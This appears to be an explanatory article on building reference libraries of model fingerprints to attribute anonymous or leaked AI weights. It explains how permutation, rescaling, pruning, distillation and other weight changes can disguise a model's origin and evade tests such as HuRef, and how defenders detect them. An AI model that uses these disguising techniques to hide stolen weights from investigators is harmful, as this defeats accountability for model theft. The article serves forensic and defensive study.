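# Reference Libraries of Model Fingerprints for Attributing AI Weights

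## Why does attributing model weights need a reference library?

A reference library of model fingerprints is a collection of measurements from AI models of known origin, which investigators can compare with a model of unknown origin. They use it for attribution, which means finding out which developer trained a model when the file has no label or one they have no reason to trust. Police collections of DNA profiles work on the same principle and have the same weakness, which is that a trace can lead to a person only if the collection holds a sample from that person or a relative.

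By 1 November 2026, an anonymous account named burner22 on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, had set up a page for a model of about 14 trillion parameters, with 7.72 terabytes of data in 772 parts. In *numbat*, burner22 described the model as an unfinished version of the next large model from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. This claim is unverified. A government might ask who trained the model.

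The page gives weak reasons to believe the uploader. According to burner22, the codename "numbat" appears in Anthropic source code that leaked in March 2026, but anyone could have borrowed it after the leak. The design is plausible for a new Anthropic model, but a forger would also pick a plausible design. The remaining arguments are that the numbers in the files decode without errors and the sizes agree across all the parts. Files filled with random numbers in the right format would pass those checks too. Running the model could rule out that kind of fake. If the model proved capable, its size would narrow the possible sources to organisations that could afford to train one, but would not show which of them did. Confirming that it came from Anthropic would require comparing the files with weights known to be Anthropic's, which the company keeps private.

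People have already misidentified a model's developer by guessing from its design and behaviour. In March 2026 a model called Hunter Alpha appeared without a named developer on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models through one interface. The Telegraph India's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* explains that people suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek because the model's advertised size and capacity resembled what local media expected of DeepSeek's next model, and because the chatbot gave the same end date for its training data as DeepSeek's own chatbot. The model came from Xiaomi, the phone and car maker, whose AI team is run by a former DeepSeek researcher. Xiaomi settled the question by claiming the model, but a government can't count on a developer doing so when the model file is stolen or dangerous.

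### Weights and their descent

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as billions of numerical parameters that represent the model's knowledge. The weights and the architecture, which specifies how the numbers are combined, together determine what the model does. Training usually starts from random values and adjusts them over many steps, while the developer periodically saves copies called checkpoints. For instance, the numbat page identifies its file as the checkpoint at step 1,830,000 of a run of about 1.96 million.

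Few models in use come directly from one such run. Anyone who has the weights of a finished model can train it further on a smaller body of material, which is called fine-tuning. The starting model is then the base model of the new one. People also quantise models (store each number with fewer digits), prune them (remove weights that contribute little) and merge them (average the weights of several models). A model's lineage is the chain of models from which it descends. Merging gives a model more than one parent, a complication that existing methods for tracing descent do not address, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

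Lineage follows training runs rather than companies, so if one company trains two models from separate random starts, neither descends from the other, even if the same engineers built both. Attribution therefore requires matching the unknown file to a known model, then using a trustworthy record of who trained that model to link the file to a developer. If the file in the numbat claim were a genuine checkpoint from a fresh Anthropic run, a library holding the weights of every earlier Claude model might still contain no relative of it.

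### Why an exact hash is not enough

The standard tool for recognising files in computer forensics is the cryptographic hash. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit string, called its hash. Identical files always have the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. If an investigator's file has the same hash as one a developer has registered, the two files can be treated as identical.

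The smallest change to the file produces an entirely different hash, and the distance between two hashes doesn't show how similar the files were. A hash therefore can't distinguish a copy with one altered digit among trillions from a different model. Fine-tuning, pruning, quantisation and reordering parameters all normally prevent a hash match, and *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) lists them among the common techniques for easily modifying weights obtained without authorisation.

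Reordering deserves a closer look because it costs almost nothing and leaves the model's behaviour alone. Take two successive layers of a simple network, which turn an input x into W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and σ is a function that acts on each number separately. Let P be a matrix that shuffles the order of the units in the middle. Replace W₁ by PW₁ and W₂ by W₂P⁻¹. Because σ treats every unit alike, the two shuffles cancel:

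W₂P⁻¹σ(PW₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x)

Apart from rounding, the network computes what it computed before. Its file now has a different hash.

A hash can fail to match even when nobody has tried to disguise the weights. According to the numbat page, the file is a quantised copy that a team made for testing, and the training weights in their original number format never left the company's computers. Even if all of this were true, a registered hash of the original checkpoint would not match the upload. A hash of the finished model would not match either, because the upload comes from an earlier step.

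Attribution thus needs a measurement that changes little when the model changes a little. A fingerprint, in the sense used from here on, is a measurement of a model's weights or behaviour that stays nearly the same in the model's descendants and differs in unrelated models. Write F(M) for the fingerprint of model M, and d for a measure of the distance between two fingerprints. The comparison of an unknown model S with a known model A comes down to whether

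d(F(S), F(A)) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the investigator chooses. Set it too high, and unrelated models pass as relatives, a false match. If it is too low, fine-tuning hides real descent. How researchers build F is the subject of the next section; what matters here is that the formula contains A. Without a sample of A, or a fingerprint that somebody computed from one, there is nothing to put in its place.

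### Three tasks, three sizes of library

Researchers use "provenance" for several questions that need different amounts of reference material. The narrowest, called verification, is whether a file descends from model A. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) defines the problem this way, counting a suspect model as positive if someone made it from the base model by later processing, such as further training or quantisation, and as negative if someone trained it independently from scratch. The comparison needs only one reference model, but to set τ, the investigator also needs some pairs of models known to be unrelated.

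Verification suits disputes in which someone already suspects a particular source model. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 case in which a team released a model called Llama3-V that derived from another group's MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without proper attribution. After public scrutiny, the team acknowledged this and withdrew the model. Anyone could obtain both models and compare them. A government with an anonymous file is in a worse position, because it has the whole suspect file but may have no access to the model from which the file may descend. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* assumes the reverse, that the tester has full access to the base model, typically as its owner, and perhaps only limited access to the suspect. The government can ask the company that owns the possible source model to run the comparison, but then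 it has to trust a party that may not want to admit a leak.

Identification means determining which of N known models the file descends from. The investigator computes d(F(S), F(Aᵢ)) for every model Aᵢ in the library and picks the model with the smallest distance, which requires a sample of each candidate. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports high accuracy on an identification test with 76 derivative models, using a fingerprint based on how a model internally represents refusing a request. Such results are encouraging about the fingerprint, but they depend on the library containing the right model. Some model in the library will always be nearest to the unknown file, even if the file descends from none of them.

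So the investigator must also be able to recognise when the source is none of the N, which in the notation above means that even the smallest distance exceeds τ. This requires a more extensive library, with enough unrelated models of different kinds to show how far apart unrelated models normally are, and enough known descendants to show how far fine-tuning can move a model from its parent. Even then, finding no match is evidence for an unknown developer only to the extent that the library covers the possible sources, a problem discussed in a later section.

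Verifying the uploader's claim about the numbat file might take only one sample, if it came from the right training run, but ruling out every other developer would take samples from all of them.

A government comparing one unknown file with a few hundred candidate models would run short of samples well before it ran short of computing power, because it needs only one comparison per library entry. According to Casper and colleagues, testing whether two particular models are independent takes little computing power. They also describe a more ambitious goal, a map of descent across all of Hugging Face, for which current methods would need millions of pairwise comparisons.

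### Measured fingerprints and embedded marks

The fingerprints described so far are passive. An investigator measures something that training left in the model, which requires no preparation by the developer. A developer can also insert a mark on purpose, by training the model to give a set response to a secret input or by writing a faint pattern into the weights that someone with the right key can read. Xu and colleagues call the first kind "intrinsic" fingerprints and the second kind "invasive" fingerprints. Here, "fingerprint" means only the measured kind, and "embedded mark" means the inserted kind, which much of the literature calls a watermark.

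The difference matters most for models that have already been released. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* points out that a watermark cannot protect these models, whereas a passive fingerprint needs nothing in the model beforehand. Embedded marks also depend on the developer's cooperation, and there is little public sign of it. Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance techniques in the technical reports and model cards of prominent open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. They caution that a developer may use a technique without reporting it, which is quite likely for a mark whose value depends on secrecy. Some marks in the weights are hard to remove, but Casper and colleagues judge that even these remain vulnerable to attacks that combine several kinds of modification.

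Embedded marks also require reference material. To find a mark, an investigator needs the secret input or key, and also needs reason to believe that the key belongs to the developer who claims it. The library then stores keys instead of weights or measurements, but a developer that wants to stay hidden will not supply its secret input or key.

### Where samples can come from

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. The library's maintainers can keep a copy, fingerprint it with today's method and fingerprint it again when a better method appears, all without asking the developer's permission. But they can only get the weights the developer chose to publish. Developers normally don't release intermediate checkpoints or weights from abandoned training runs, and a thief might take one of those.

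Closed models sold through an interface, such as Claude, provide less reference data. A customer can record such a model's answers to a set of prompts and compare them with the unknown model's answers to the same prompts, but can't use methods that compare weights directly, because the closed model's weights aren't available. The developer may also be unknown. Hindustan Times' *Mystery AI model Ox Alpha draws developers with free access*, from August 2026, reports that a growing number of companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, had launched models that year without at first claiming them. Records of such a model's answers are of little use as a reference until a credible source identifies its developer.

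Outsiders can neither download nor query some models, including those that companies have not yet released. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that the public learned of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in March 2026 because a misconfigured publishing system exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents. Only selected customers were testing the model at that point. Later that year Anthropic published cryptography results obtained with versions of Claude not yet open to the public, according to ynet's *כולם חשבו שה-AI פיצח את ההצפנה של האינטרנט. ואז הגיעה האמת*. In both cases outsiders at least knew that a model existed and whose it was. They may not know even that about a model from a secret state programme, which would leave an investigator with no sample and no name to list as missing. The numbat file, if genuine, would belong with these inaccessible models,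 and so would the weights whose theft or leak would worry a government most. That is the argument for asking developers to deposit samples or fingerprints with a third party in advance, under conditions on who may open them and when.

### Who trained it and who released it

Attributing a model to its developer does not show who put the file online. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, later confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model. According to Xu and colleagues, Mistral had provided it under early access, and an employee of a business partner had made it public. Even a perfect fingerprint match would have identified only Mistral, not the employee.

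Developers can sometimes trace a leak to one recipient's copy by embedding a different mark in each copy they distribute. The mark can't identify the person responsible, because it would be the same whether a careless employee leaked the copy or a thief stole it from the recipient's systems.

Knowing a file's base model is even less help in finding who fine-tuned or published the file when the base is open-weight. If an unknown file turns out to descend from Qwen3, then Alibaba trained its base model, but anyone who downloaded that base could have fine-tuned and published the file. To find that person, a government needs other evidence, such as the hosting site's account records or the access logs of whoever held the weights before.

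## How are two sets of weights compared?

An investigator who holds both the unknown file and a candidate's weights could subtract one from the other. Fine-tuning usually moves each weight only a little, so small differences throughout would be strong evidence of descent. Large differences are much weaker evidence against it, because the reordering trick described earlier can also produce them.

A network small enough to check by hand shows how thoroughly reordering changes the numbers. It has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, and it leaves out the function σ between the layers to keep the arithmetic simple:

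W₁ = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and W₂ = [5, 6]

Each row of W₁ belongs to one hidden unit. For an input x the network computes W₂W₁x, where

W₂W₁ = [5·1 + 6·3, 5·2 + 6·4] = [23, 34]

Swapping the two hidden units turns W₁ into [[3, 4], [1, 2]] and W₂ into [6, 5]. Every position in both matrices now holds a different number, but the product is [6·3 + 5·1, 6·4 + 5·2], which is [23, 34] again. Rescaling also preserves the product, which is still [23, 34] if the first row of the original W₁ becomes [10, 20] and the first entry of the original W₂ becomes 0.5.

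Changes like these are called symmetries of the network. A real model has thousands of hidden units in each layer, so it has an enormous number of equivalent orderings. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how reordering affects a naive comparison of weights, using Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta with about 7 billion parameters. The comparison puts each model's weights into one list and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated. A reordered copy of Llama-2-7B scored 0.39 against the original, even though it behaves the same. Vicuna, a fine-tuned descendant that behaves differently, scored above 0.99.

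Researchers can get around this in two ways. They can compute an invariant, which is a quantity that the symmetries don't change, such as [23, 34] in the example. Or they can work out which units correspond and put them in the same order before comparing the weights.

### Invariant products

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers and updates these lists layer by layer. Each layer includes an attention step, in which a token draws information from other tokens. For two tokens with lists x and y, written as rows, the model computes a query xW_q and a key yW_k, and then multiplies them to decide how much attention one token pays to the other:

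(xW_q)(yW_k)ᵀ = x(W_qW_kᵀ)yᵀ

In this basic form, no operation comes between W_q and W_k, so a change to one can cancel a change to the other, and only their product, W_qW_kᵀ, affects the output. The same holds for W_v and W_o, the matrices that carry the information itself, and their product, W_vW_o.

The 2024 method HuRef builds its fingerprint from products of this kind. According to *ImF* (2025), HuRef relies on the directions of a model's parameter vectors staying stable after pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. Xu and colleagues say HuRef derives its invariant terms from both the attention matrices and the feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately after the attention step.

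The product W_qW_kᵀ is not quite enough, because someone could also reorder the coordinates of x throughout the model. If P is the matrix for that reordering, M = W_qW_kᵀ becomes PᵀMP. The embedding table E, which holds the starting list for each token, becomes EP. Multiplying by the embeddings on both sides cancels the reordering:

(EP)(PᵀMP)(EP)ᵀ = EMEᵀ

HuRef compares the invariant terms of two models by cosine similarity. It can also turn each model's terms into a picture, so that a person can spot similar models at a glance. HuRef also includes a cryptographic proof, which belongs with the discussion of deposits.

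HuRef works well after ordinary fine-tuning but poorly after very long further training. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba made by training Qwen2.5-7B on another 5.5 trillion tokens. The score was only 0.57 standard deviations from the average for unrelated models, far too close to count as a match.

Wang and colleagues' method, GhostSpec, handles the order of the coordinates differently. It uses the singular values of W_qW_kᵀ and W_vW_o, which are the amounts by which each matrix stretches space along its main directions. Reordering the coordinates does not change these amounts. In the small example, swapping the two inputs turns [23, 34] into [34, 23], and the only singular value is √(23² + 34²) ≈ 41 either way.

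GhostSpec keeps only the largest r singular values of each product, because earlier work had found that fine-tuning mainly affects the small ones. It rescales them to run from 0 to 1, giving ŝ, and takes the average squared difference between a layer of model A and a layer of model B:

d = (1/r) Σₖ (ŝ_A,k − ŝ_B,k)²

If the models have different numbers of layers, an alignment algorithm finds the cheapest way to pair them in order, with a penalty for each layer it skips. The average distance along that pairing, d_path, then becomes a similarity score:

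similarity = 1 − 1/(1 + e^(−k(d_path − τ)))

Here k sets how steeply the score falls and τ is the threshold distance, at which the score is exactly 0.5.

The test set had 55 pairs built around Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The reordered copy of Llama-2-7B that had defeated the naive comparison scored 0.98. A heavily pruned descendant of Llama-2 with only 1.3 billion parameters scored 0.89. Unrelated models mostly scored near 0, but OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model with no common ancestry, scored 0.5025, just above the threshold for counting as related.

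### Matching the units first

Zeng and colleagues begin by working out which disguises a transformer tolerates. A transformer rescales each token's list before using it, and it rotates queries and keys according to the token's position. Both steps restrict how far someone can alter the weights without changing the output. Their analysis leaves a reordering P, sign flips D and an overall scale c for the embeddings, plus a rotation U for each query or key matrix. Apart from what further training adds, a disguised copy B of model A then satisfies

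E_B ≈ cE_A PD

W_Bᵀ ≈ c⁻¹DᵀPᵀW_AᵀUᵀ

where W stands for a query or key matrix, in this paper's convention.

AWM first recovers P and D from the embeddings. For the tokens the two vocabularies share, it computes the cosine similarity between every column of E_A and every column of E_B. It then solves a linear assignment problem to find the one-to-one pairing of columns with the greatest total absolute similarity. The pairing gives P, and the signs of the paired similarities give D.

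That leaves the rotation U, which has too many unknown numbers to estimate reliably. AWM avoids estimating it by using centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For a matrix X, the table K = XXᵀ records how similar each row of X is to every other row. A rotation drops out of this table, because (XU)(XU)ᵀ = XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. CKA compares the tables of the two models:

CKA(X₁, X₂) = HSIC(K₁, K₂) / √(HSIC(K₁, K₁) · HSIC(K₂, K₂))

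Much like a correlation coefficient, HSIC measures how strongly the entries of two tables vary together after centring. AWM uses a version corrected for small-sample bias and averages its absolute value over the query and key matrices of all layers. A comparison takes under 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

The AWM evaluation used 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. The related pairs covered six kinds of modification, with ten pairs each: fine-tuning, long further pretraining, reinforcement learning, extension to images or sound, pruning, and "upcycling", which turns an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model. The unrelated pairs were all the possible pairings within two groups of ten models, one group with 7 billion parameters per model and the other with 13 billion. No unrelated pair scored above 1.5%, and AWM separated related from unrelated pairs without error. A later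 section discusses how small a false-match rate 90 pairs can establish.

Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta pruned from a much larger model, was the descendant that AWM came closest to missing. It was about 12 standard deviations from the unrelated average, whereas every other descendant was more than 100 away. Severe pruning therefore seems to be the hardest of the six modifications for AWM to handle.

A similarity score can be badly misleading if nobody has calibrated it on unrelated models. In the same evaluation, REEF, an earlier method that uses CKA to compare models' internal activations on sample texts instead of their weights, gave a similarity of 96% for Llama-2-13B and OpenLLaMA-13B, which were trained independently. AWM gave 0.5% for the same pair.

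### Statistics of each layer

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, use a much simpler measurement, which other researchers call the parameter-distribution fingerprint. For each of the four attention matrices in layer l, they compute the standard deviation of the weights:

σ_l = std(W_l), for l = 1, …, L

The method produces four sequences of L numbers for each model. It correlates each sequence with the same sequence from the other model, stretching the shorter one by interpolation if the models differ in depth, and averages the four correlations. Reordering the entries of a matrix cannot change their standard deviation, so the method needs no matching.

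They used it to argue that Huawei had built Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, although Huawei reports training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens. The average correlation between the two models was 0.927, while most other pairs they compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

Later results make a correlation of 0.927 look much less remarkable. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) applied the fingerprint to 27 pairs of independently trained models, and five pairs scored above 0.927. One of them, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, scored 0.956. The correlation alone therefore doesn't establish Yoon and colleagues' claim about Pangu, but they may still be right, because they have other evidence, including similar patterns in the feed-forward matrices.

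Chen and colleagues propose a measurement of their own, the spectral trace:

t(W) = √tr(WᵀW) = √(Σᵢ sᵢ²)

where the sᵢ are the singular values of W. This equals the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. They compute it for seven kinds of matrix in each layer, the four attention matrices and three feed-forward ones. They then correlate the resulting sequences across layers and average.

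The spectral trace is closely related to the older fingerprint. The weights in an m × n matrix W usually average about zero, in which case t(W) ≈ √(mn) · std(W), and multiplying by a constant factor doesn't change a correlation. The two methods should therefore give nearly the same result for the attention matrices. Any improvement presumably comes from the feed-forward matrices, which Yoon and colleagues left out because upcycling can alter them directly.

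The new measurement is meant to recognise models that come from the same developer without one descending from the other. Chen and colleagues compared the 27 independent pairs with 10 "same-series" pairs, such as Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, which share a design and a training procedure but differ in size. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random same-series pair scores higher than a random independent pair, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.256 for AWM, 0.655 for the parameter-distribution fingerprint and 0.850 for the spectral trace. All three methods scored 1.000 at telling same-series pairs from pairs that share a base model.

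The reported AUC of 0.256 for AWM may be wrong. It would mean that AWM usually ranks independent pairs above same-series ones, but the individual scores in the paper's appendix imply an AUC of about 0.72. The broader finding still holds, since half of the same-series pairs have AWM scores in the same range as independent pairs.

Whether this is a defect in AWM depends on what the investigator wants to know. Two sizes of one series are normally trained from separate random starting weights, so a test of descent should score them near zero. But a test that could still recognise the developer would be very valuable for attribution, because it could link a model from a new training run, such as the one in the numbat claim, to the same company's older models.

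The spectral trace is not reliable enough for that job. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, from different companies, score 0.62, while Meta's Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B score 0.45. For a new model, pairs from successive generations are the more relevant comparison, and their signal is weaker. Four pairings of Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 models average 0.479, between the averages for independent models (0.311) and models in the same series (0.650), and one of the four pairings scores 0.310. The score for Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B also fell from 0.617 to 0.029 after Chen and colleagues added slight random noise to the weights.

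They also offer a finer measurement for models that share a base, which compares the directions of the singular vectors instead of the sizes of the singular values. The score between Llama-3.1-8B and its fine-tuned versions fell from 0.976 to 0.889 as the share of a training set used for fine-tuning rose from 10% to 100%. An investigator who has already found the base model could use this score to estimate how heavily someone modified it.

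### Exact p-values from shuffled copies

All the scores above need a threshold. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) instead computes a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much similarity if the two models had been initialized independently at random.

They turn the reordering symmetry to their advantage. Before training, the weights are random, and any order of the hidden units is as probable as any other. Standard training methods treat all the units alike. Had the units started in a different order, training would have produced the same model with its units in that different order. Writing A for the training process, θ⁰ for the starting weights and π for a reordering, this condition is

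π(A(θ⁰)) = A(π(θ⁰))

A shuffled copy of a trained model is therefore exactly as likely to result from the training run as the model itself. Statisticians call such copies exchangeable. An investigator can make thousands of them for almost nothing, whereas repeating the training run could cost millions of dollars.

Suppose that model 2 has nothing to do with model 1. Then it has no reason to resemble model 1 more than it resembles shuffled copies of model 1. The test makes T copies, measures how similar each is to model 2, and computes

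p = (1 + number of copies more similar to model 2 than model 1 is) / (T + 1)

with a random rule for ties. With 99 copies, none of them closer than the original, p is 0.01. If model 2 does descend from model 1, its 500th hidden unit still resembles the 500th unit of model 1, and shuffling destroys the resemblance.

Getting a p-value below 0.01 this way takes more copies, so Zhu and colleagues also derive a shortcut. They match the hidden units of the two models by linear assignment and check how closely the matching follows the original order. For independent models the matching is a random ordering with known statistics, so they can compute a p-value for each layer and combine these into one.

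The researchers tested 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, forming 210 pairs, 69 related and 141 independent. The shortcut gave every related pair a p-value too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion more tokens, 37.5% of the number originally used to train Llama 2. The researchers also trained two models with the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data, and the tests did not wrongly flag them as related.

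Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if their random starting weights were chosen independently, even if one learned from the other's outputs, a practice called distillation. If a thief used a stolen model only to generate training data for a new one, the two models would be independent by this definition and would pass the test.

The p-value only limits false alarms, so the test can still miss related models. If somebody fine-tunes model 1 and then shuffles the hidden units, the test will probably not detect the link. A robust version handles this case by using the structure of the feed-forward blocks in many transformers. Each hidden unit has one row in a "gate" matrix and one in an "up" matrix, and reordering the units moves both rows together. The robust test runs sample text through both models, matches units once by their gate activations and once by their up activations,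 and checks whether the two matchings agree. The matchings agree for related models, no matter how someone has shuffled the units.

This robustness removes the test's exact guarantee. Shuffling doesn't affect the result, so every shuffled copy of model 1 gets the same score as the original, and the original can't be ranked against them. No other argument shows that the two matchings must be unrelated in independent models. Zhu and colleagues could only check this by experiment, and on the 141 independent pairs the output behaved much like a p-value. They also replaced each of Vicuna's 32 feed-forward blocks in turn with one trained from scratch, and the test still linked Vicuna to Llama-2-7B. The robust test also works across different architectures. It identified the layers of Llama-3.1-8B that Meta had used to initialize Llama-3.2-3B.

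They also compared miqu-1-70b, the leaked Mistral model, with Llama-2-70B and found that the two are not independent. An investigator whose library held Meta's models but none of Mistral's would have got an overwhelming match and might have concluded that the leak came from Meta.

### Detecting the random start itself

If unrelated models differ because of their independent random starts, it might be possible to fingerprint the start directly. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) claim to do this in *SeedPrints*. They fed random sequences to untrained models and found that each model strongly favoured some next tokens over others. The favoured tokens depended on the seed, the number that determines the random starting weights.

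Training overwrites most of this preference, but not all of it. For each affected token, some random inputs make the token more probable than other inputs do, and the trained model partly keeps that ranking of inputs. The correlation between the rankings before and after training is tiny, about 0.006, but it stays above what chance would produce.

The test feeds the same random inputs to both models and selects the outputs with the lowest average values in each. For each output selected in both models, it computes the rank correlation between the two models' values across all the inputs. It then checks whether these correlations are higher than those from random numbers. The models are classed as having a common origin if p < 0.01.

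Tong and colleagues trained small 12-layer models from four seeds. Each trained model matched its untrained starting point, with p-values between about 0.007 and 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, and models with different seeds did not match. They then continued training on very different material. On the parameter-distribution fingerprint, a true descendant trained on code scored only 0.489, while a model from a different seed trained on children's stories scored 0.950. Their own test classified both models correctly. It was also nearly perfect on 696 pairs from a public benchmark of larger models, where the strongest existing method did equally well.

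The evidence that the method detects the seed comes from the small models. If the method also detects the seed in large models, one sample from any point in a training run could identify every other checkpoint of that run. This would be useful for attributing an unfinished checkpoint like the numbat file.

### What the library must store

The methods differ enormously in how much reference material they need. The sizes below are for Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers.

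| Method | What the library must store | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter-distribution fingerprint | Summary: 4 numbers per layer | 128 numbers |
| Spectral trace | Summary: 7 numbers per layer | 224 numbers |
| GhostSpec | Summary: singular values of two products per layer | At most 262,144 numbers |
| HuRef | Summary: invariant terms for an agreed list of tokens | Depends on the list |
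| SeedPrints | Summary: outputs on random inputs fixed in advance | Depends on the number of inputs |
| AWM | Embeddings, query and key matrices | 18% of the weights |
| Independence test, exact version | One feed-forward matrix per layer, in its original order | 21% of the weights |
| Independence test, robust version | Full weights, to run the model | 100% |

The smallest summaries have the weakest results. A library of 128 numbers per model would be easy to assemble, but it would have identified Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek's model as likely relatives. AWM and the independence tests have the best evidence, but they need a large part or all of the weights. GhostSpec is the most promising compromise for developers who won't share their weights, although the OPT-6.7B result suggests it needs testing on many more unrelated models before anyone relies on it.

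SeedPrints uses random inputs that must match the model's width, so the library would need a separate fixed set for each width. Someone with access to the weights would also have to run the inputs through the model.

### Frontier size and mixture-of-experts models

The largest model named in these experiments is Qwen2.5-72B, and most of the tests used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. If the size on the numbat page is correct, that file is nearly 200 times larger than Qwen2.5-72B. The formulas apply at any size, and chance agreement should be even less likely in larger matrices because they contain more units to match. These are reasons to be optimistic that the comparison would work on a file that large, but they don't show that it would.

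Many large models also have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains several alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. This adds a symmetry, because someone can reorder the experts and adjust the router to match without changing the model's output. AWM, GhostSpec and the parameter-distribution fingerprint use no feed-forward weights, so reordering the experts doesn't affect them. The independence tests rely on feed-forward units and would first have to match the experts in one model to those in the other.

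The existing tests of this design mostly cover upcycling. Zeng and colleagues included ten upcycled models, and AWM linked all of them to their ordinary ancestors. Comparisons between two mixture-of-experts models are much rarer, but the same test set includes one, in which AWM matched a further-trained version of Mixtral to Mixtral. The correct answers are sometimes in doubt. Zeng and colleagues list a Mixtral model as a descendant of Mistral-7B, whereas Chen and colleagues treat Mixtral as a separate member of the same series. AWM gives Mixtral and Mistral-7B a score of 0.67, about 80 times the highest score for any of the 27 independent pairs, which suggests shared weights.

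Zhu and colleagues found changes to the weights that evade HuRef's tests. No method described here has been proven to survive every deliberate attempt to remove the fingerprint.

Researchers could partly close the gap in size today by running AWM and the independence tests on the largest open-weight mixture-of-experts models and their published fine-tunes, whose true lineage is usually on record. Testing on closed frontier models would need the developers' help.

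## What does Hugging Face's model tree record, and what does it miss?

Most public evidence about which models descend from which is on Hugging Face. The site gives each model a page, usually with the weights and a description called a model card, and links related models' pages into a "model tree". No other public site holds as many models, so anyone building a reference library of open-weight models would start there.

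### How a model gets its parent

The links in the model tree come from the people who upload the models. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a card can open with a block of machine-readable entries, including one called base_model, where the uploader names another model on the site. Hugging Face then shows that parent on the new model's page and lets visitors search for everything derived from it.

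Each link in the tree has one of four labels: "finetune", "quantized", "merge" or "adapter". Hugging Face infers the label, but the uploader can override it. For a merge, the uploader lists two or more parents. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, most often trained with LoRA, that is added to a base model whose own weights stay fixed. If an adapter's page holds only the extra weights, an investigator has to combine them with the base before comparing the result with another model.

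Hugging Face's documentation describes no check that the named parent is the real one, such as comparing the two models' weights, so a base_model entry is only the uploader's claim. Someone could fine-tune Qwen and name Llama as the base.

Even mistakes that a simple program could catch have got into the metadata. One model's card listed the model as its own base, and a Hugging Face employee, victor, asked the owner to delete the entry because it was breaking the tree (*remove base_model*). Another employee, davanstrien, proposed adding missing links for a quantised copy of a Llama model (*Add base_model metadata*) and for an IBM model (*add base model metadata*), and the owners accepted both. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) also found models wrongly labelled as quantised and quantised models with no such label (*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*).

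A well-documented lineage is easy to follow. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion as an example because its model cards describe the descent of versions 1.1 to 1.5 in unusual detail. Versions 1.3 and 1.4 both started from the weights of version 1.2, which started from version 1.1, the root. An investigator whose unknown file matched version 1.4 could get to the root in two steps, and would find versions 1.1 to 1.4 under the account of one research group, CompVis.

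Version 1.5 was under a different account, runwayml, and its page has since disappeared. In the Atlas paper, Horwitz and colleagues counted 3,038 broken references to it. The models with these references can't be traced back even one step on the site.

### Known relatives for testing fingerprints

Despite these flaws, the tree is useful for testing fingerprints because it puts weights and declared lineage in the same place. A researcher can download a parent and its child and check whether a fingerprinting method finds the relationship. The evaluations of AWM and the independence tests each used fewer than 70 related pairs, but Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, assembled 150,951 parent–child pairs of language models from the site.

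With that many pairs, researchers could measure how often a method misses a descendant after each kind of modification. They could also test long chains, since a fingerprint that survives one round of fine-tuning may not survive five rounds with a merge in the middle. In the Atlas paper's analysis of over 314,000 models, only 55% of language models were one step from their root, and more than 5% were at least five steps away.

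The declared links can be wrong, though. If a fingerprint fails to match a declared parent and child, the fingerprint may be at fault or the uploader may have named the wrong parent, so researchers would have to check each disagreement. The tree is much weaker evidence that two models are unrelated, since a missing link may only mean that nobody filled in the field. To measure false matches, researchers still need models whose separate training runs are well documented. Most people who declare a parent also have no reason to disguise the weights, so these pairs don't show whether a fingerprint still works after someone has tried to hide a model's origin.

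### Recovering lineage from the weights

When the uploader hasn't named a parent, researchers can often infer one from the weights. Horwitz and colleagues (2024) call this task Model Tree Heritage Recovery, or MoTHer. It goes further than the pairwise tests described earlier because it involves working out which of two related models came first and how all the models in a collection are related.

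The method begins with distance. For models u and v with L layers, it measures how far apart the weights are in each layer and takes the average:

D(u, v) = (1/L) Σₗ ‖uₗ − vₗ‖

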